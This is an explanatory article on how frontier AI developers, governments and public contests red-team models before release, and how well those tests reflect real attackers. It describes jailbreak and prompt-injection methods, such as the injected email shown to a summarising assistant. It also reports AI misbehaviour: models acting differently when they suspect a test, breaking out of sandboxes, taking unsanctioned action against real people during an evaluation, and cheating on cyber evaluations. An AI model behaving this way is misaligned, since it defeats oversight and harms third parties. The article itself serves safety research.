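# Red-teaming and purple-teaming of frontier AI models before release, and how well they anticipate real attackers

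## What red teams, purple teams and tabletop exercises are

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and attack a system in a structured way to find its flaws before someone hostile does. Armies developed the practice, and computer-security specialists later adopted it. Since about 2022, the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) have used it to look for ways a new model could do harm. The developer pays or invites the attackers, fixes some of the flaws they find, and usually reports the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning a customer's account.

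Purple-team and tabletop exercises are closely related to red-teaming. In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders share findings as they work and retest each fix. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and talk through a scenario without carrying out any attacks. In all of these exercises, someone stands in for the real attacker, and military planners knew long before generative AI that a stand-in can be wrong about the enemy.

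### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. Red teams at that time modelled one particular enemy.

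The term "red team" later broadened. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, alongside groups that play the adversary. Some groups that played the adversary did not imitate anyone in particular. In the early 1970s, for example, the US Navy set up a programme to find weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. Its staff used physical principles and operational realities to work out what an enemy could do, and set aside cultural and political differences. The board considered the programme a success.

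Computer security kept the older meaning for longer. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, formed red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses declassified documents to describe the agency's best-known exercise, held in 1997. An NSA team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to force a change in American policy. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available online, the team got far enough into Defense Department networks to degrade military command and control. One of its officers later said the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used about 30% of what it could have. The shock led the department to create a joint command for network defence in December 1998.

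The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists a similar definition, in which a red team is an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's capabilities against an organisation's defences. The aim is to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Feffer and colleagues distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for security holes in a computer system without necessarily emulating a particular adversary.

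The term then spread to generative AI. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the term eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Testers can find such flaws without imagining an adversary. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reflects the same shift in its two definitions. In cybersecurity, red-teaming emulates realistic attacks and helps the defender understand an adversary's likely capabilities and goals. For frontier models, it is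 a structured search for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, with no mention of an adversary's goals.

Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking to see how broadly the term "red-teaming" had come to be used. The methods ranged from writing prompts by hand to tampering with a model's training data. Sixty-nine of the papers covered harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data or writing material for online fraud. The survey covers an early period. It concludes that red-teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater".

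Majumdar and colleagues make what looks like the opposite complaint, that AI developers have narrowed red-teaming. They say it began as a way of questioning an organisation's assumptions, including whether to build a system at all, and has shrunk to looking for faults in a finished model. The two complaints are compatible. More kinds of output now count as findings, but only the model itself is examined, and both changes have made the enemy less clearly defined.

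### Who takes part

Suppose a developer is about to release a model whose rules forbid it from helping anyone break into a company's network.

The red team consists of people or programs that pose as malicious customers and try to get useful help with an intrusion from the model. They record what they tried and which attempts worked. The blue team builds, runs and repairs the defences. It consists of the engineers who trained the model to refuse, the staff who maintain the filters and the analysts who read the alerts. In the traditional form that NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes, the blue team must defend against attacks over a significant period in realistic working conditions, while a neutral white team referees.

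A purple team is the red team and the defenders working together. For example, a red-teamer might find that the model will help with an intrusion if the request looks like routine maintenance, and show this to the engineers the same afternoon. The engineers adjust a filter, the red-teamer tries variations, and both sides check that genuine network administrators can still get their questions answered. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for tests of financial firms, allows anything from discussion around a table to technical trials, but does not let this joint work replace the covert attack. The same reasoning applies to AI, because defenders who know what is coming cannot show whether they would have noticed it.

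A developer needs only a room to run a tabletop exercise. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks those present what they would do in their own jobs, as NIST's *tabletop materials* entry describes. The facilitator might begin with a customer who has asked an unusual number of questions about one brand of network equipment. An hour later, a hospital that uses this equipment reports intruders. The players discuss who can suspend the account, who calls the hospital, and whether anyone knows how long the company keeps its records of conversations. In the simplest version, described in *Exercise Descriptions* from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, the scenario stays fixed while the players work through a list of problems. *Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise Tips*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends adding facts that look innocuous and later prove serious, and others that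 contradict what the players know or distract them.

This kind of tabletop exercise tests people and plans. It can reveal that nobody has the authority to suspend an account at the weekend, which testing the model with hostile prompts would not, but it cannot show whether the model would have helped the intruder. Other tabletop exercises ask participants to play the attacker and plan how they would use the model.

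### What they attack

"The model" can mean several different things, and a result for one of them need not hold for another.

The bare model takes in text and returns text. Its developer may already have trained it to refuse some requests, or may give it to testers before that training. The product that customers use adds further safeguards around the model: classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones; monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations; and staff who can close accounts. The developer may also turn the model into an agent, which uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or browsing. The bare model can at worst give an intruder good advice, but an agent may carry out part of the intrusion itself.

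Microsoft's tests before the release of Bing Chat, one of the Frontier Model Forum's case studies, show why it matters whether a team tests a model or the product built on it. More than 20 of the company's specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 later attacked the chat product, with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds. They started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, because many risks arise only from how a product uses the model.

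A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work on only one request, or only some of the time. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. This makes it much more useful for breaking into a network, which takes many steps, because the intruder does not need a new way past the safeguards at each step. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may still fail against the product if a classifier blocks the answer before it reaches the user.

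In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model, whereas in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user or developer. If the company in our example has an agent that sorts its email, an intruder could send a message with hidden instructions to pass on confidential files. A safeguard that looks only for malicious users would miss this attack, because the employee who started the agent has done nothing wrong.

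The threat model determines which of these attacks deserve testing. It describes who might attack and with what aims, skills, resources and access. For our developer, one threat model is a teenager with a free account and one evening to spare, and another is a criminal group with skilled hackers, dozens of accounts and several months. If a red team of five experts needs two weeks to find a jailbreak, that is reassuring about the teenager but hardly about the group. Feffer and colleagues found that researchers did not agree on what to assume about attackers. Some assumed that attackers could only type prompts, while others assumed that they could corrupt the training data or had the computing power to search for attacks automatically. One question they propose for any red-teaming exercise is whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's.

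### What a test can answer

If a red team reports that a model helped with an intrusion, the finding might be evidence about what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or what an attacker would choose to do. Each of these questions needs a different test.

To learn what a model can do, testers remove or bypass its safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours probing whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The company taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring used in its public products. In our example, testers might give the model a practice network and record how far it gets and how much human help it needs. They ultimately want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does the harmful task with the model than with the other means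 available. One alarming answer does not show that the uplift is large. According to Anthropic's account in the Frontier Model Forum paper, a model adds substantially to such dangers only if it is precise and reliable across a variety of tasks.

To learn whether the safeguards hold, testers instead attack the finished product with all of them switched on. Results from either kind of test can mislead people who treat them as results from the other. If a model refuses every request about intrusions, testers still don't know what it could do for someone who finds a jailbreak. A jailbreak that yields only useless code is a real failure of the safeguards, but it doesn't yet pose much danger.

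What an attacker would choose to do is the hardest of the three to test, because real attackers don't take part. Red-teamers are paid, have permission and don't fear arrest, and their task is often finished once the model gives a forbidden answer. A criminal trying to steal a company's money might prefer another model with weaker safeguards, an old piece of hacking software or a bribed employee. He might also use the tested model only for routine work that no rule forbids, such as translating messages. Results on capability and safeguards are therefore not a reliable guide to how many attackers will use a model or what they will use it for.

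The number of successful attacks of a given kind is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Red-teaming can estimate that share for the kinds of attack the testers thought of, but it can't show how many attempts people will make. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed about a hundred times if people make ten thousand attempts, while one that works nine times in ten does no harm if nobody outside the laboratory tries it. The number of attempts also depends on the success rate, because attackers who find one route closed may move to another.

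A red team can try to guess the attacker's choices, as the Cold War teams did. The usual error is mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany (2019) defines as the biased assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's worldview, values, goals and way of deciding. The Defense Science Board listed it among the typical failures of teams that play an enemy. AI specialists seem especially prone to it, because they find ingenious jailbreaks interesting but not crude ones. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

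An exercise can be useful without getting the attacker right. The roles in Eligible Receiver were assigned, so its outcome was not evidence that North Korea or Cuba had any such plan. It did show that the military could not respond properly to a fast-moving attack on its networks, and Martelle recounts that a real incident only months later, SOLAR SUNRISE, pointed to the same weakness. But a developer deciding which attacks to guard against first needs some evidence of what attackers do. This usually comes from threat intelligence, the evidence that investigators gather about actual attackers. Even the Navy's submarine programme, which had begun with what was physically possible, turned in the mid-1980s to assessing the intelligence agencies' findings.

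## Expert red-teaming before release

In an expert campaign, a developer gives specialists access to a model for days or weeks before release and asks them to make it fail. The specialists might be virologists, network-security consultants or people who know a region's politics well. OpenAI and Microsoft have described in detail how they run such campaigns. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI works with outside experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's in-house red team had carried out by October 2024.

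### Deciding what to attack

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which abilities they expected training to improve. They also consider which kinds of misuse caused trouble before and how customers will use the model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who would suffer and who or what would cause it. For cybersecurity, testers ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or more accurate, or lets less skilled people carry it out. Outside experts can then add to the list, but the threat model still leaves out any attacker that neither they nor the staff think of.

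Microsoft's team first asks what harm a product could do where customers will use it, then looks for ways someone could cause that harm. For each one, the team records the system under attack, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that lets the attack succeed, and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message containing a prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The assistant then shows the user a malicious link, and the impact could be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

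The actor in this scheme can be harmless, and Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary customers who run into a failure by accident. This helps the product team, but it makes a count of findings a poor measure of what malicious users could do.

Testers save effort when they know what a model can do. Encoded requests are useless against a small model that cannot decode them, but a larger model may be vulnerable to them. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which customers want but which may also make a model easier to jailbreak. The setting matters too, since a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write a story.

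Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise red teams to try simple attacks first. Many academic attacks use gradients, which are calculations from inside the model that show how to change an input to get a chosen output. These attacks need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Microsoft's testers found that attacks written by hand often worked as well or better. In one test of a model that accepts pictures and text, the picture input was much easier to jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of 100 web pages that had evaded an automated phishing detector. The attackers had used easy visual changes and knowledge of their trade.

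Microsoft's team often combines several simple techniques against a whole product, because the weakness may be outside the model, for example in a database. This is the most direct attempt in either paper to make red-teamers behave like real attackers.

### Choosing and equipping the testers

The choice of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in people with experience of misleading images and biased portrayals. Recruiters also consider languages, location, age and gender. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist companies. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presented an alliance between Microsoft's red team and universities, independent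 researchers and regional experts.

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a tally of published testing periods.

Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives an unfair advantage to outside experts who have their own research or business interests. They also warn that people who spend days thinking like adversaries and reading harmful material may suffer psychologically, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support. All this makes a campaign expensive, which limits how many people a developer can hire and for how long.

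OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Testing an early version, before the safeguards are in place, gives the company time to act on what it learns. But early versions do not always give representative responses, and later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing a nearly finished version leaves less time to close gaps in the safeguards. Testers may therefore receive several versions during one campaign.

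Testers may also receive different interfaces. A programming interface lets them send many requests automatically, while the ordinary chat product is closest to what customers see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side, with set questions about them.

If the company is looking for unfamiliar risks, it tells the testers to explore as they like. In a more structured campaign, it gives them a particular subject, a threat model and a reporting format. Each tester usually records the request and the answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this record-keeping to become more complicated as models hold longer conversations and use more tools.

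### From findings to a release decision

After the testing, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they may write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. The graders need to understand the subject. For example, they can't judge how dangerous a laboratory protocol is unless they can tell whether it would work or only looks plausible. This requirement gets harder to meet as models improve.

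Some findings lead directly to fixes. Testers of an earlier DALL-E system found that harmless-looking substitutes for forbidden words could produce sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that its voice mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice. OpenAI added safeguards against this and tests to detect it in future.

Developers turn other findings into automatic tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in how it handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more requests like the testers' and checked automatically whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) presents such repeatable tests as a main product of a red-teaming campaign. The company has kept the practice. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September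 2026, it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

Red-teamers do not normally decide whether a model is released. At Microsoft they only identify risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Ahmad and colleagues do not say how many findings, or how severe a finding, would lead OpenAI to stop a release. They write that red-teaming should be paired with thresholds set outside the company and with ways of holding developers to account for the risks testers discover.

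Anthropic compares its results with thresholds, but applying them takes judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

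### What recent campaigns found

To inform such a judgement about the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use it on demanding scientific tasks in November 2026. Some of the tasks were about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task thought they could not have finished it in 16 hours without help. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

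Fifteen days of saved work is a large uplift, if the graders' estimate is right. Both time estimates depend on people imagining how they would have managed without the model, which is hard to do accurately. The low feasibility scores suggest that working faster had not yet led to a workable plan. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but complained that the company had not explained what result would have crossed it.

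According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside groups also examined the model: Frontier Design, the non-profit evaluator METR, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's own tests included more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain an agent, to measure how often the model would break out to complete its task. The possible adversary in such tests is the model itself, so the results have little bearing on what human attackers would do.

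OpenAI's campaign for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, shows how access to several versions of a model can help. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It tested the model with all its safeguards, with the biological classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, and refused them less often than previous models had in the same condition. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test.

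Customers would not have encountered this failure, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. But an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance, and testing only the finished product would not have revealed this. SecureBio's work therefore improved the protection, even though it did not show that anyone could have got past the full safeguards.

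OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities separately from the safeguards. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also observed that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones in some tests. It responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. Developers therefore cannot rely on red-teaming of an earlier model, because its successor can be easier to jailbreak.

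Google's latest models are harder to compare on this point. Gray Swan, an outside company, runs its own tests on each new release and reports the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single jailbreak attempt on Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, had a 5.7% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. The chemical figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. These tests cover released models, so they cannot show what Google's own testers found beforehand.

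A red team may also overestimate how often a model would refuse a real criminal if the model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produced remarks about a suspected test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. OpenAI reported more signs of such suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

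### How long testers get

The tally by miclchen lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed, and omits models with no published duration. Its compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, corrected some entries after spot checks, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table shows the tally's main entries since 2025, followed by SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

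| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
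| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

The entries do not all measure the same thing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is four weeks from access to release, but only three weeks of evaluation. The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days and METR counted calendar weeks. The eight days for GPT-5.5 run from 2 to 9 April, inclusive.

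A long testing period may also include little time with the version that customers get. SecureBio received the updated candidates for GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, a week before it delivered its final report. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tally includes only one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024 without access to its internal workings.

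Calendar time is a crude measure of effort. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5. That is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. This is substantial, but a popular model's users can put in more hours than that in a single day. Only a small fraction of those users would be trying to break the model, but they can keep trying for as long as it is available.

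The table gives no sign that outside testers have gained time as models became more capable. The longest active evaluation was of GPT-5, and the shortest came six months later. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the table has so few entries and the organisations did different work. It does show that a respected institute named on a system card may have done only a few days of work.

### Testing by governments

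The UK and US governments have their own testers. AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. A year later, CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. VentureBeat compared the outside testers of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found AISI, CAISI and METR listed for all four.

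Some of this work continues between releases. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI described this as an ongoing collaboration that did not depend on any one launch. Such an arrangement gives testers time to learn how the defences work.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of progress in safeguards. Its testers recorded how long an expert took to find similarly effective universal jailbreaks for two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because an attack that was already public worked on 98% of the requests. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which worked on 89%.

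Even so, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Once jailbroken, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

The differences between systems were as striking as the improvement over time:

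| What the testers compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological requests, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Anyone who can download a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off the surrounding classifiers. The developer cannot repair copies that people already have. The gap between biological and other requests arises instead because developers have built classifiers especially for biology, where they can block more without inconveniencing as many legitimate users. A strong result on biological weapons therefore does not show that the safeguards against fraud or hacking are strong.

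More capable models have not automatically had better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at AISI, attributes the progress in safeguards mainly to developers' investment in classifiers and additional training.

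Davies also calls the time an attack takes "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and his team has developed more sophisticated methods as defences improved. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a novice doesn't have to discover an attack that somebody else has published. The 10-minute result came from such an attack, so search time is a much better measure of the first attacker's effort than of later attackers' effort. The institute also didn't measure whether the forbidden answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

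Government testing has had failures too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers now have to prevent powerful agents from acting outside the test. The institute also found that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

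### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Under the code, as quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems.

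Few of the outside tests in the table lasted that long. METR had GPT-5 for about 20 working days before release but evaluated it for only three weeks. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 working days, and AISI had only three days with Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers therefore often have only days for work that the code expects to take about a month. A developer may still have followed the code, because its own staff may have tested the model for much longer.

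In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, directed NIST to develop red-teaming guidelines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any.

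### The charge of security theater

Developers have considerable freedom to choose which experts to invite, what to let them test and how much to publish. Feffer and colleagues had this freedom in mind when they warned of "security theater". They object that a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without committing to a particular threat, method or standard of success. The public hears that experts attacked the model and assumes that it is safe.

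Some evidence supports them. Some cards do not disclose how long outsiders had access, and a developer can choose testers who are likely to look for some problems and miss others. The link between findings and release is also loose. thezvi writes of Anthropic's threshold decisions: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. According to the passage of Anthropic's card that miclchen quotes, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

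Ahmad and colleagues, who are red-teamers at OpenAI, concede much of this. They write that red-teaming is no panacea, citing Feffer and colleagues, and acknowledge that a campaign tests a product at one moment while the product keeps changing. They also think secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing a new jailbreak could help attackers. They suggest that developers disclose which versions they tested, when, on what subjects and with what kinds of experts. They say outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks and reduce conflicts of interest, and that the company can turn the examples these experts find into tests for every later model.

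Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the sceptics mainly by defining their method more precisely. A finding that names the actor, the weakness and the impact is easier to check than a general assurance that experts tried to break the system. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which a developer runs a fixed set of questions and reports a score. Benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's testers, for instance, wanted to know whether a persuasive model could run a spoken scam from beginning to end, so they built a working demonstration by connecting one to ordinary speech software. This showed that such a scam was technically possible, but not whether real victims would fall for it or whether criminals would attempt it.

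The charge of theater is too strong for the testing itself. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's finding, and AISI's results show that a skilled attacker now needs hours to get past some safeguards that once took minutes. The charge has more force against how developers use the results in public. "Experts tested this model" could mean three days of testing or three weeks, on an early snapshot or the final product. The experts may also have attacked the model's strong biological safeguards while its defences against fraud remained weak.

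## Public contests and bounties

A developer can also invite the public to attack a model and pay for results. In a contest, entrants compete for prizes by making models break their rules. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report flaws of a specified kind. Because the organiser pays little for failed attempts, it can involve far more attackers than it could afford to hire.

Public contests attract people no developer would think of recruiting, and some of them try things a specialist would not. But contests differ from real attacks because the organiser has to decide in advance what counts as a win, entrants have permission to attack, and the prizes have little in common with the proceeds of a crime.

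### DEF CON 31

The event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 drew 2,244 people over two and a half days. They attacked eight language models, according to the organisers' transparency report, whose executive summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives the organisers' count of 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that winners received a graphics card and that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes each for anyone who tried them all.

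The tasks ranged from cybersecurity to misinformation and human rights. One participant, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, got a model to reveal the first ten digits of a hidden credit-card number but not the rest. The same writer noted that the event, unlike traditional red-teaming, did not try to emulate real attackers. The organisers wanted thousands of people with different experience and ways of speaking because they would better reflect how the public will use the models. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told ITPro Today that a typical professional red team offers a narrower range of perspectives.

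The contest's most successful strategies, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Contestants who spoke with authority about a subject could get the model to agree with false statements. According to the report, innocent users may do the same by accident. These findings are useful to a developer, but they concern everyday failures more than deliberate misuse.

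The executive summary gives no overall success rate. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with additional layers of safeguards, and the conversations were not labelled to show which company's model was used. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that the organisers accepted that public red-teaming cannot replace other measures, and that the event covered only text models.

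### Anthropic's classifier contests

Anthropic used a bounty to test a single defence, its "constitutional classifiers". A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One classifier checks requests, and another can stop an answer while the model is still producing it.

In the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), entrants had to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An answer counted if its score against a list of relevant details was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the entrant got the model to answer.

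About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no single report answered more than five, and the most successful entrant answered six across several reports.

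This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so customers would have found it nearly unusable. The bounty hunters did not attack the less restrictive classifiers that Sharma and colleagues also built.

Many of the best reports exploited the scoring. Some entrants reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, then collected points for any relevant facts in the answer. Others got the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to mention details on the graders' list. As Sharma and colleagues observe, attackers look for the weakest part of a system, which here seemed to be the grading. A criminal would gain nothing by this, because a long answer full of irrelevant detail doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

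One report revealed a flaw that a criminal could have used. A programming error in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic held a public demonstration with eight levels, each requiring the answer to a forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The first person to pass every level did so within six days, after entrants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, according to Anthropic figures quoted by The Decoder. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, another had a nearly universal one, and the other two used several different jailbreaks.

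The 3,700 hours are the total time all participants spent before somebody succeeded, including those who failed. The first winner spent at most 144 hours if working alone. A developer that wants to know how long one determined expert takes needs a record of that person's own time, which the UK AI Security Institute keeps in its tests.

The outcome shows that the earlier bounty's thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak were not good evidence that nobody would find one. The two contests had different questions, prizes and entrants, so comparing them doesn't establish whether the defence had become weaker. Anthropic has since rebuilt the classifiers in response to what attackers found.

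### Contests on agents

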